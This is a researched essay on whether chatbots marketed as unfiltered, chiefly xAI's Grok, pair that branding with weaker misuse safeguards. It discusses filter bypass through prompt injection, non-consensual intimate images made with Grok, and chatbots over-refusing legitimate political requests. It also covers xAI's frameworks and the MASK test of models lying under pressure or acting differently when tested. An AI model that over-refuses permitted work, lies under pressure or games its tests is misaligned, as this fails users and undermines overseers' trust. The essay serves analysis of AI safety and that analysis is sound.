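# Do chatbots sold as unfiltered or anti-woke also have weaker safeguards against misuse?

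## What "unfiltered" can mean: opinions, adult content and misuse

Almost every company that sells a chatbot trains it to decline some requests, which many users dislike. Since 2022 a few companies have courted those users with chatbots advertised as "unfiltered", "uncensored" or "anti-woke", the last meaning free of the progressive politics that critics see in better-known chatbots. The most prominent is Grok, made by xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and his rocket company SpaceX bought in February 2026. xAI promised at launch that Grok would answer questions other chatbots rejected. The company also built Grok into Musk's social network, X, where in January 2026 users had it digitally undress real people in photographs on a very large scale.

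People use "unfiltered" for the removal of quite different limits, so the word alone doesn't show that the undressing was part of what was promised, though that may turn out to be true.

### What a chatbot may decline

If a user asks for the strongest case against immigration, or whether a certain president was any good, a cautious chatbot may refuse or hedge so heavily that the user learns nothing. Both requests concern contested opinions, and answering them frankly injures nobody. Complaints about censorship often start with this kind of refusal or hedging. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how models describe political figures in many languages, classes outright refusals as "hard censorship" and answers that leave things out as a softer kind.

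Companies disagree about whether chatbots should supply legal content that is sexual or coarse, such as an erotic story about two invented adults or a string of insults. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a user who asks for a "roast" should generally get one. It has moved more slowly on erotica, postponing a planned adult mode several times and then leaving it without a launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). xAI's Grok has a "Spicy mode" that allows sexual images and videos, and sexual uses account for "well over half" of Grok's traffic, according to a report covered by Bell (2026) in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*.

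The remaining group, misuse, covers requests that would harm someone else if the chatbot fulfilled them. A user might ask how to make nerve gas, or ask for a week's worth of threats to send to a former partner. A user might also upload a classmate's photograph and ask for a nude version. The result would be non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent. If the classmate is under age, it is child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

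How explicit a sexual image is does not determine whether it is misuse. A very explicit picture of an invented adult can be harmless, while a fairly tame picture of a real colleague in underwear she never wore is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Spicy mode on its own therefore falls under adult content, but a user can turn it to misuse by uploading a single photograph of a real person.

Customers do not always make these distinctions. Grok users have complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, and one complaint, which Novak (2026) obtained through a records request, gave the article its headline, *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*. The way models word their refusals may add to the confusion. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of refusals across several models, found that most models justified their refusals in ethical terms and only 6% of refusals cited a policy.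 If a user gets a moral lecture for requesting a crude joke and another for asking about a poison, both may understandably feel like the same censorship.

In their written policies, OpenAI and xAI both distinguish misuse from controversial opinions. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI ruled out bomb-making instructions and violations of privacy, and in the same passage encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions. xAI set out a similar policy in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), a published report on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Grok should refuse requests that show a clear intent to break the law, "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries", where over-refusing means declining harmless requests. The policies are not identical, since xAI's test is the law and some harm is legal in some places. Still, a reader with only these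 two documents would struggle to guess which company sells the unfiltered product. To find any difference in safety, we have to look at what the companies built and how their products behave.

### Where a company can stop a request

A misuse safeguard is any measure meant to stop a user, such as the one with the classmate's photograph, from harming others with a model. Companies use several of these measures together.

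xAI says it first trains Grok 4.1 on examples of appropriate responses to both harmless and harmful requests, so that refusal becomes part of how the model behaves. The company then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A system prompt is quick to rewrite, which makes it the obvious tool in an emergency, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that such prompts affect a model's output less than further training does.

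An input filter is a separate program that blocks certain requests before the model answers them. xAI filters requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. In xAI's own tests, the filter missed 3% of plain requests for restricted biological knowledge, and 20% when the request also contained a prompt injection, which is text written to mislead the system. OpenAI checks the model's replies as well. With GPT-5, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a second, slower model checks whether the user may see the answer.

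Product settings matter at least as much for images. A company decides whether its chatbot will edit photographs of real people, and whether everyone can use the feature or only paying or age-checked accounts. It can also loosen a setting for a few people. For example, OpenAI planned to give vetted life scientists a less restricted GPT-5.

If the picture gets past the earlier safeguards and is posted on a social network, the only safeguard left is the platform's moderation, which can remove posts and ban accounts. Moderation can be very weak. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites an earlier audit in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual content to X, which removed none of it within three weeks. X acted quickly when the researchers complained of copyright infringement instead.

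Every layer depends on staff, who write the training examples, review suspicious accounts and update the filters when users find new wording that gets past them. OpenAI has experts on biological threats look at flagged conversations. A company that loses these staff may see no change for a while because the filters keep running, but nobody is repairing them.

One layer of safeguards can catch what another misses. When OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning model on hard prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosecurity, training alone produced a safe reply 92.1% of the time, leaving about one prompt in thirteen for the monitors to catch. Testing only the model can therefore make a well-guarded product look less safe than it is. It can also make a product look safer than it is if the weakness is elsewhere, such as in an image feature that the test didn't cover.

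A chatbot's politics and its safeguards against misuse don't have to change together. Its political outlook comes mostly from training and the system prompt. A company can change that outlook without touching a filter for nerve-agent content or a rule against editing photographs of strangers, since neither is political. But safety also depends partly on training and the system prompt, so changes there can affect both. Staff who train a model to lecture and refuse less, without specifying which refusals to keep, may accidentally weaken its resistance to misuse.

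### Three invented chatbots

Value differentiation means that AI providers differ in the political, moral or stylistic outlook of their models, while safety differentiation means that they differ in how well they prevent their models from being used to harm people. Bundling combines the two, so that a customer who chooses the unfiltered outlook also gets weaker safeguards.

A tester could put the same contested political questions and misuse requests to three chatbots and record each one's answer rate, the share of requests it fulfils. A lower answer rate on misuse requests is safer.

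| Invented chatbot | Answer rate, contested political questions | Answer rate, misuse requests | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2% | 31% |
| B | 95% | 2% | 48.5% |
| C | 95% | 20% | 57.5% |

B differs from A only in outlook. C is as open as B about politics, but it fulfils 200 out of every thousand misuse requests, compared with 20 for B, so it bundles political openness with weaker safeguards. A customer who is tired of A's evasions can switch to B without losing any safety. If nobody sells B, that customer has to choose between A's evasions and C's weaker safeguards.

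The last column combines the results into one score for "willingness to answer", which hides these differences. B, the safe, frank chatbot, is 9 points from C, the dangerous one, and 17.5 points from A, so B looks more like C than A. Tests that count every refusal as censorship, or every refusal as safety, make the same mistake.

xAI reports that Grok 4.1 answered 7% of several thousand harmful requests when it reasoned before replying and 5% when it did not, which is much closer to B than to C. But xAI wrote the requests itself, so these rates can't be compared directly with another company's. The reasoning version's rate was 14% on AgentHarm, a set of explicitly malicious tasks, such as fraud and harassment, that a model carries out step by step. None of the published refusal tests covers photo editing. A single product may well resemble B on weapons and C on pictures of real people, so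 products have to be compared separately on each kind of misuse.

### Why switching does not protect the person in the photograph

If customers find A preachy, they can leave, and A's maker loses their money. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) models this pressure with one user and several AI providers, none of which quite shares her aims. It shows that if some weighted mix of the providers' aims comes close to hers, competition can serve her as well as a single model built to her wishes. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to many users who disagree with one another. It proves that if a similar condition holds and providers can tailor models to each user, then in every equilibrium (where no provider can gain by changing its strategy alone), every user does about as well as she would with a model aligned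 to her.

For political outlook this is good news, and it is a fair argument for having chatbots with different views. But the mathematics leaves out harm to others. Each user's payoff is a function *u*(*a*, *y*) of her own action *a* and the state of the world *y*. It doesn't depend on what other users do, and people who use no chatbot have no payoff. By the same logic, competition also helps a user who wants to humiliate a former girlfriend, provided that some company gains from pleasing him.

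*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, which is whether an AI system does what its operator wants, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on everyone else. A chatbot that turns a photograph of someone else into a nude image does what the user asked but harms the person pictured. Korinek and Balwit think social alignment conflicts call for governance because better engineering alone will not settle them.

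The person in the photograph is seldom the customer and often not a public figure. Fontana and colleagues found that 85.9% of the conversations in which Grok produced such images on X in February and March 2026 targeted a single person, and that private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets. Leaving X or subscribing to a more careful chatbot would not have protected them, because a user can attach a photograph from anywhere.

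Harm from misuse sometimes comes back to the company through lawsuits, nervous advertisers and customers who object. But *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a paper on what happens to models when companies tune them to win audiences, points out that the public usually bears such harms, and that the organisations responsible may answer for them only once they are found legally liable. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) describes a similar problem in a theoretical model of AI agents that divert their owners' computing power to unauthorised tasks. Investors there allow for the risk of a shared loss when they decide what to pay, but each treats the size of that risk as given, so they can invest more than is best for everyone overall. Pinter studies disobedient agents rather than malicious users, but in both cases those who add to the risk bear only part of the harm.

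### Three explanations

Suppose that an unfiltered chatbot does turn out to have weak safeguards. Why would it?

The branding may weaken safeguards against misuse. A company that has promised not to refuse will find each new refusal embarrassing, and the customers it has attracted will complain about every limit, as some of Grok's did. In *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok*, a blog post on suits by Virginia and Oregon, O'Shei (2026) accuses the operator of removing controls to "market its models as rebellious". O'Shei offers no evidence about motives, though, and names a second one in the same sentence, the pursuit of engagement.

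That second motive, the pursuit of growth, offers a separate explanation. xAI entered the market after OpenAI had won a huge audience, and a late entrant needs something the leaders will not offer. A provocative slogan and thin safeguards both cost little, and sexual images bring in traffic. If this explanation is right, the slogan and the weak safeguards go together because both come from the pursuit of growth, and dropping the slogan would do little to strengthen the safeguards.

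Some evidence suggests that safeguards may be failing across the industry, and that failures in chatbots sold as unfiltered may just be more visible. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5 found that its faster model did significantly worse than its predecessor on threatening hate and on exploitative sexual content, although the company's reviewers judged the sexual failures to be of low severity. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that guardrails OpenAI promised in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as described when the organisation Common Sense Media tested them. This is weaker evidence about harm to outsiders, because the teenagers were themselves the users. Grok's failures are also easier to see, because it posts its pictures on a public network where journalists can count them, while most ChatGPT conversations stay private.

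Cases where safeguards change but branding does not can help distinguish these explanations. If branding causes weak safeguards, we should expect little improvement under the old slogan. Any improvement should be shallow or short-lived, or coincide with the company quietly toning down the slogan. A lasting improvement under the same slogan would be strong evidence against branding as the full explanation, because unchanged branding cannot by itself explain a change in safeguards.

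The growth explanation allows for such changes. It predicts that a company will tighten safeguards when fines, bans or the demands of large buyers make laxity expensive, and loosen them when it badly needs users. It also predicts that the company will introduce refusals on nerve agents early, because they drive away almost no customers, and limits on sexual images late and reluctantly, because those images attract traffic.

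If weak safeguards are an industry-wide problem, rival chatbots should have similar answer rates on the same test at the same time, and should improve roughly together as techniques spread. A sharp rise or fall in the answer rate of only the company that sells its chatbot as unfiltered or anti-woke would be hard to explain this way.

Branding and growth will be the harder pair of explanations to separate, because a company in xAI's position both markets its chatbot as unfiltered or anti-woke and needs more users. Pressure from a regulator could also raise safeguards under either explanation. Records of what managers told their staff would help, as would the behaviour of an established company that changed its model's politics without needing to build an audience from scratch.

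## 2022 to 2024: the first uncensored chatbots and the launch of Grok

Uncensored chatbots predate Grok and began as a response to ChatGPT. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a Twitter user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to "turn off the woke settings for GPT". Mollman (2023) recalls in *Elon Musk touts ‘real-time access to X’ as ‘massive advantage’* that Musk commented that training AI "to be woke – in other words, lie" was a deadly danger.

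By April 2023 American conservatives were posting examples of chatbots' refusals. The Washington Times (2023) described chatbots that refused to give one side of disputes over climate change or gender identity, and a widely shared case in which a chatbot would not say a racial slur even to save the world from nuclear devastation. The slur is a poor test because nobody will ever face that choice. One-sidedness is a more serious complaint, because a chatbot that argues for only one side of a dispute has in effect taken a position, whether or not its maker meant it to. Refusing to argue either side would only make it unhelpful.

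That month Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be "politically correct", and that he planned a rival called TruthGPT. Zahn (2023), in *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'*, treated political bias in chatbots as a significant risk but reported that experts questioned Musk's neutrality. These early complaints were all about opinions or offensive words, not about ChatGPT refusing to help with crimes.

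### The volunteers' models

Volunteer programmers released uncensored chatbots before Musk launched Grok. *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* (Thompson, 2023), a New York Times report, described dozens of independent chatbots that had appeared within a few months. Some volunteers took open models, whose files anyone can download, and altered them to refuse fewer requests of all kinds.

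Eric Hartford released one of these, WizardLM-Uncensored, in May 2023. He had admired ChatGPT but grew frustrated when it refused to answer questions on ethical grounds. "I want an answer, I do not want it arguing with me," he wrote. He also made a political argument that Democrats, Republicans, Christians, Muslims and every other interest group each deserved their own model.

This is a plea for value differentiation, but Hartford's WizardLM-Uncensored answered more requests without being a Christian or Republican model. Some of those requests were for help with hurting people. When the Times tested it, the model declined to explain how to build a bomb, but it offered several methods of harming people and gave detailed instructions for using drugs. ChatGPT refused similar prompts. A handful of prompts is too few to establish an answer rate, but the results place this model nearer to the invented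 chatbot C, which is open and poorly guarded, than to B. Hartford thought responsibility lies with the user, as it does with a knife or a car.

The makers of Open Assistant, which 13,500 volunteers helped to build, disagreed about how much to restrict it. The co-founder Andreas Köpf said their first safety system blocked some legitimate questions. Some volunteers wanted no limits at all. In the Times's tests, Open Assistant expressed an opinion by criticising President Biden's record and produced adult content by writing a mildly erotic scene. When asked about Covid-19 vaccines, it replied that the vaccine makers did not care whether people died, though its answer later changed.

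When people run such a model on their own computers, no company filters their requests, checks the replies or bans their accounts. The only safeguard left is the model's training, which the volunteers had deliberately loosened.

Businesses took up the idea quickly. Age Of AI, the firm behind FreedomGPT, marketed it as "censorship-free" in a press release, *Now There's an AI GPT Chatbot Without Censorship*, which appealed to free speech and privacy. 404 Media reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was funding uncensored AI, and found that such models partly answered a hateful request that ChatGPT refused.

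Makers of companion apps had a different reason for wanting fewer limits. Jerry Meng founded one such company, Kindroid, in May 2023. In an article reposted by Low (2024), he explains that starting from an AI without the usual guardrails lets users shape a companion's personality freely, so that it can suit a "New York artist" as well as someone from the deep South. Unless the company then adds its own safeguards, customers who only wanted a particular personality also get a model with weaker protection against misuse.

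### What xAI promised in November 2023

xAI announced Grok in a post dated 3 November 2023, xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), and Musk added slogans of his own on X over the following days. He called Grok "based", internet slang for holding unfashionable opinions without apology. When a user wrote that Grok looked like the solution to the "monstrosity that is WokeGPT", Musk agreed that it was, according to The Latch.

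| Slogan or promise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Useful to people of "all backgrounds and political views" | Opinion |
| "Based", and the solution to "WokeGPT" | Opinion |
| "A bit of wit" and a "rebellious streak" | Mostly tone; adult content if the jokes turn coarse |
| Will answer "spicy questions" that most other systems reject | Undefined; could be any of the three |
| Will empower users "subject to the law" | All three, with the law as the limit |
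| Will work towards safeguards against "catastrophic forms of malicious use" | Misuse, with a promise of protection |

xAI's boldest promise was about "spicy questions", a term it did not define. *Elon Musk Announces Grok* (2023), a news report, noted the omission and described the model as having "fewer guardrails than the competition". When Fortune (2023) asked ChatGPT what it would decline to answer, ChatGPT's examples included questions about political bias. If xAI meant questions like these, its promise was about opinion.

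Musk demonstrated Grok by posting its reply to a request for step-by step instructions for making cocaine. The reply was largely a joke. The first of its four steps was to get a chemistry degree, and it ended by saying that it was "just kidding" and that making cocaine was illegal and dangerous, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s AI startup xAI unveils Grok, its first generative AI chatbot*. Musk then posted a second screenshot with more detailed instructions, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s new AI bot will help you make cocaine*. He pointed out that the information was already on the public web. The screenshots are therefore weak evidence that Grok gave anyone dangerous help, but better evidence of how it was marketed, because Musk chose a misuse request to show off its sense of humour.

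Days earlier, at an AI safety summit in Britain, Musk had called AI "one of the biggest threats to humanity". The two positions are compatible if he is worried about catastrophe, and xAI's announcement is worded that way. Its only commitment on misuse is to "work towards" safeguards against "catastrophic" kinds, which would include nerve gas. Beyond a general reference to the law, the announcement contains no specific promise about misuse that harms one person at a time, such as a fake nude of a classmate or a week of threats to a former partner. It includes test results for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but no figures for refusals.

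But Grok was a different kind of product from Hartford's. Like OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, xAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. xAI also did not set out to make a sexual product. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, found that the company originally advised staff on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing content, to avoid teaching the chatbot to make it. That advice changed in 2025, the year xAI introduced Spicy mode.

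Grok did not fully match its political slogan either. When it reached paying subscribers in December 2023, it gave progressive answers to some questions. xAI had not yet managed to train it to have the outlook the company advertised.

### The case for a chatbot that refuses less

The best evidence that xAI was addressing a real problem came three months after the launch. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, examined six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, but not Grok. They asked the chatbots for the main arguments behind controversial statements, such as that transgender women should not compete in women's tournaments or that white Protestants hold too much power in the United States, and for Facebook posts supporting and opposing each statement. Such material might be painful to some people, but it was not intended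 to harm anyone and did not count as incitement to hatred under international human rights law.

The chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts. They would also often argue only one side of an issue. Every chatbot refused to write a post against transgender women's participation in women's tournaments, while most wrote one in favour, according to the researchers' article on the study, which KnowTechie republished. Many voters and some sports federations hold the view that the chatbots refused to argue. The conservatives' complaint of the previous spring was correct, at least on this question.

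Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama argue that chatbots should refuse fewer requests because people increasingly use them to learn and write, so a refusal limits both what people can find out and what they can say. International human rights standards allow limits on speech only where the rules are clear and proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as protecting other people's rights. The two researchers accept that these standards do not bind private companies, but they consider them a sensible benchmark and judged all six companies' rules on hate speech too vague and too broad to meet it.

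They also point out that a social media post goes out to the public, whereas a chatbot's answer goes to the one person who asked for it. A standard test for incitement counts how widely the speech spreads, so one would expect chatbots to have looser rules than social networks, but the chatbots' rules appeared to be stricter. Yannic Kilcher, a co-founder of Open Assistant, had made the point more bluntly to the Times, saying that he could keep 10,000 fake news articles on his hard drive and nobody would care until he got one into a reputable publication.

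This is a strong argument about opinions, and I can see no good reply to it in the case of the one-sided refusals.

The privacy of a chatbot's answers offers much less protection once the chatbot is attached to a social network, as Grok was, because a user can then post an answer publicly with one click. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama still wanted companies to block bomb-making manuals, plans for school shootings, biological weapons, malware and child exploitation material. Their argument supports the hypothetical chatbot B, which is frank about politics and strict about misuse.

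The numbers need some caution, because the two researchers call their evidence anecdotal and accounts of its size differ. The republished article mentions 140 prompts, while a later account from FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, gives 268. Still, the public had by then seen examples for itself. Early in 2024 Gemini produced pictures of people of colour in historical settings where the people had been white. Some commentators called this "woke" and others blamed a clumsy attempt to correct for bias, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *AI chatbots refuse to produce ‘controversial’ output* (2024).

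Grok was more willing than its rivals to engage with contentious opinions, but they narrowed the gap. In The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies*, a follow-up from October 2025, Grok 4 earned a perfect score on contentious political prompts. By then outright refusals had become rare across the industry, and the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had notably improved. Some over-refusal remained in 2026, when the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that models refused 14% of requests for politically critical material about countries with permissive speech laws, and 34% of those about countries with restrictive laws. Google does not sell Gemini as unfiltered, but Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for flyers, the same result as Grok 4 Fast, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*.

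### The image generators of 2024

Grok could not generate images until August 2024, when xAI added the feature for paying X subscribers. xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024) mentioned it in a single sentence, as an experiment with FLUX.1, a model from the German start-up Black Forest Labs. The post listed no restrictions on what users could make. The Verge (2024) noted that users could publish the images straight to X, "with seemingly few guardrails in place to prevent abuse".

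ETCentric's *xAI’s Grok-2 Generates Realistic Images with Few Guardrails* reported that subscribers soon made fairly realistic pictures of Bill Gates, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in compromising settings. OpenAI's DALL-E image generator had rules against pictures of politicians and copyrighted material. GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?* linked Grok's loose rules to Musk's boast that it was "anti-woke", but also reported some restrictions, including a ban on nudity.

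Pictures of politicians are hard to classify as political opinion or misuse. An absurd picture of Trump is satire, and banning it restricts political opinion. But it is misuse to make a believable picture of Harris doing something she never did, because it can deceive voters and damage her. xAI's looser rules allowed both kinds of picture in 2024, a presidential election year. DALL-E's rules prevented some of the deception but also blocked much harmless satire.

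Haste, as well as ideology, may explain some of this. Black Forest Labs had launched only on 1 August, twelve days before xAI announced the partnership, which left xAI little time to build and test safeguards around the new model. But xAI could still have released the feature with strict limits and relaxed them later.

After four months, xAI replaced the borrowed model with its own image model, Aurora, which appeared for some users on 7 December 2024, disappeared the next day and returned with a formal announcement on 9 December, according to Engadget's *Grok’s new ‘Aurora’ image generator is back* (2024). Early users shared pictures of Altman and Musk that looked very much like photographs. Aurora also had loose restrictions on copyrighted and trademarked material but apparently would not show nudity, according to TechRadar's *Grok accidentally releases a new AI image maker for a little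 while*. Musk responded to the early release by saying it was "just the beta version" and would improve fast.

xAI presented the looseness as a matter of ability. In xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024), the company praised Aurora's realistic portraits and its precise rendering of "real-world entities". One of its sample pictures showed Musk as a character in the television series *Rick and Morty*, which combines a real person with someone else's copyrighted work. The Decoder's *xAI's Aurora image model becomes official, built from scratch* (2024) reproduced a comparison, credited to xAI, in which Google's and OpenAI's generators refused to draw Musk while others complied. In that comparison a rival's safeguard looks like a defect.

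### What was known about misuse by the end of 2024

Outsiders had very little evidence of how Grok handled requests for help with weapons, fraud or harassment. They had Musk's cocaine screenshots and xAI's promise to work on safeguards, but neither the Grok-1 nor the Grok-2 announcement included the rate at which the model answered harmful requests. Grok's safeguards might have been as strong as ChatGPT's or much weaker.

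More was known about Grok's image safeguards. Grok placed fewer limits than its main rivals on pictures of real people, which was the clearest sign so far of weaker safeguards in a chatbot sold as anti-woke. It reportedly banned nudity, which suggests the company wanted some limits, but this ban didn't cover non-consensual intimate images without nudity.

The danger to private individuals was also already known. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama cited a BBC report from September 2023 about AI-generated naked images of children in the Spanish town of Almendralejo. Fifteen months later, in the Aurora announcement, xAI said that X users would "soon" be able to edit pictures they uploaded. Its example was a cat redrawn as a Japanese-style cartoon, and it gave no rule about uploading photographs of other people.

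## From February 2025: xAI's safety frameworks and missing reports

When xAI launched Grok in 2023, its only specific commitment on misuse was to "work towards" safeguards against catastrophe. It made firmer commitments in May 2024. At an AI summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that xAI and 15 other companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

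Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that covers which severe risks it tests for, by the next summit, in France, according to the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and make it possible to check whether a model had passed them. It also had to say what it would do if a model did and, in the extreme, agree not to release the model. The companies separately promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and inappropriate uses.

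These promises were voluntary, and breaking them carried no penalty. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark was asked in Parliament how Britain would get the signatories to honour them. She replied that the government expected companies to stand by their agreements and was discussing the frameworks with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

### The draft of February 2025

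xAI met the deadline with a draft. On 10 February 2025, as the French summit opened, xAI published an eight-page *Risk Management Framework* for future models "not currently in development", and promised an updated version within three months.

The draft covered only future models, and none of the models listed in xAI (2025) was released under the draft's rules. xAI (2025) later gave September 2024 as the approximate start of training for both Grok 3 and Grok 4, so both were already under way when xAI wrote the draft. The first listed model to begin training afterwards was Grok 4.1, in about May 2025, and xAI had replaced the draft by the time that model came out.

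The draft covered two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. For malicious use, xAI focused on requests that might lead to more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. For loss of control, it was concerned with models that deceive people, seek power or resist correction.

xAI named a public test for each danger but postponed the choice of limits. Where a limit should have stood, the draft had "X%" and an example. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at solving practical problems in a virus laboratory, the example was 15%, when expert virologists averaged 22.1%. xAI would count its safeguards as adequate only if Grok stayed within the limits, though it added that the benefits of a release might sometimes outweigh the risks.

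Ten days later xAI issued a nearly identical draft with a new exception that let Grok answer dangerous requests if the information was already easy to find, such as through an internet search. Musk had defended Grok's cocaine recipe with the same argument in 2023. The exception has some merit, because refusing to repeat what is in an encyclopedia protects nobody. But a chatbot can also gather scattered public facts and put them in order, and xAI warned in its next framework that this could help people make weapons faster.

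Even so, other signatories had published less. Twelve companies had published a safety policy by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. xAI was one of the twelve, while Mistral, IBM and Samsung, which had also signed in Seoul, were not. METR also observed that xAI relied on numerical tests more than most. This is an advantage once the numbers exist, because outsiders can compare a result with a limit.

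### Grok 4 arrives without a report

xAI did not publish the promised update by the end of May 2025. On 9 July it released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without a model card reporting its safety tests. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that earlier versions of Grok had also come out without one. xAI did not answer her questions about whether a card existed.

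Staff at two competitors objected in public. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible" and complained that there was no information about any safety testing. Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers. Al-Sibai quotes Barak in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* as saying that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but that competition was not the reason for his criticism.

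Their employers stood to gain from xAI's embarrassment, but anyone could confirm that xAI had published no report. Marks went further and claimed that xAI did nothing to assess safety before release. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied on X that this was false and that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, and without a report, outsiders could not judge how thorough the testing had been.

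Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its safety report, apparently breaking promises made to the US government and at international summits, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). OpenAI, too, had released models before their reports were ready. Marks conceded that both companies "have issues", but argued that they at least tested their models and documented the findings. As of July 2025, then, xAI had published no reports, while its larger American rivals had published some of theirs late.

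A missing report does not prove that a model is unsafe, because a company can test carefully without publishing the results. A company can also publish a great deal about a model that is easy to abuse. For example, Barak listed the Chinese company DeepSeek among the developers that publish reports, but in the same series of posts he described its R1 model as easy to trick out of its safeguards.

The omission still counts somewhat against xAI. A company with good results has an obvious reason to publish them, and having to publish makes it harder for managers to skip the tests when a launch is near. The omission harmed everyone outside the company more, because they had to discover Grok 4's weaknesses by using it.

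### The framework of August 2025

xAI published a finished *Risk Management Framework* and its first model card on 20 August 2025, six weeks after Grok 4's release and more than three months after its own deadline. xAI (2025) kept the two headings, malicious use and loss of control, and set one numerical limit for each.

The limit for malicious use was an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI had written the questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They covered steps towards a weapon, such as planning an attack, getting around supply controls, obtaining a pathogen and growing it in a laboratory.

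This was a better kind of limit than the examples in the draft, which applied to what a model knew and which almost any capable model would have exceeded. An answer rate measures whether the finished product shares that knowledge. But xAI did not specify whether the questions included attempts to trick the model, which makes a large difference. Grok 4.1's input filter, for instance, missed fewer than 1 in 20 plain requests about restricted biology, but far more of those that also contained misleading instructions. The model might still have refused some of the requests that the filter missed, so neither result shows whether xAI met its limit.

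xAI set no limit for other dangers. It relied on the model's general refusal training to block help with cyberattacks, on the grounds that outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional. It judged the nuclear and radiological risk acceptable because governments guard both the materials and the secret information.

xAI also loosened what it would do when something went wrong. In February it had written that, on learning of an imminent threat, it "would immediately notify" the police and "would" shut down a system if running it made a catastrophe much more likely. In August each "would" became "may". The sentence that made safeguards adequate only within the limits disappeared, and in its place xAI wrote that the need for certain safeguards "may depend" on test results. The clause allowing a release when the expected benefits outweighed the risks stayed. A model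 that crossed a limit would therefore trigger no fixed response.

### What a dishonesty rate of one in two measures

To address the risk of loss of control, xAI promised to release only models with a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test of whether a model lies under pressure. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), a tester puts the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, then asks about the same fact in a neutral conversation to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers.

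Suppose a tester has the model play a salesman for a travel agency and asks whether tourists on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. If the model answers yes in that role but no in a neutral conversation, the tester records a lie. If it dodges the question in that role, the tester records no lie, because the model has not contradicted its belief.

The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model explicitly contradicts a belief it consistently holds. A model could therefore meet xAI's limit without giving any honest answers under pressure, for example if it lied on 490 of 1,000 questions and evaded the other 510.

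AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post published soon afterwards, argued that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", in which a model pursues harmful goals of its own. The model in the travel agency is too obedient, whereas people who worry about losing control of AI fear a model that disobeys while appearing to cooperate. Such a model might recognise a test and answer honestly until it was over. xAI acknowledged in the same framework that a system may change its behaviour if it can tell it is being tested.

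xAI's later results give the criticism some support. Its dishonesty rate fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20, and xAI thought the reason might be that the newer model followed instructions better. If so, the score partly measures obedience, and says little about a model's own goals.

MASK is more useful as a test of misuse, although xAI did not present it that way. A chatbot that refuses to tell customers something it "knows" to be false is harder to use for fraud. Here, too, the limit is very lenient, since it allows lies on almost half of the questions.

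About a week after publishing the framework, xAI released the first model to exceed the limit. This was Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, and xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% in its model card. The company explained that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. xAI may well be right about the danger, and the clause on expected benefits arguably allowed the release. The company also deserves credit for publishing an unflattering figure. According to AI Lab Watch, xAI had not replied to the criticism of its framework a week after it first appeared.

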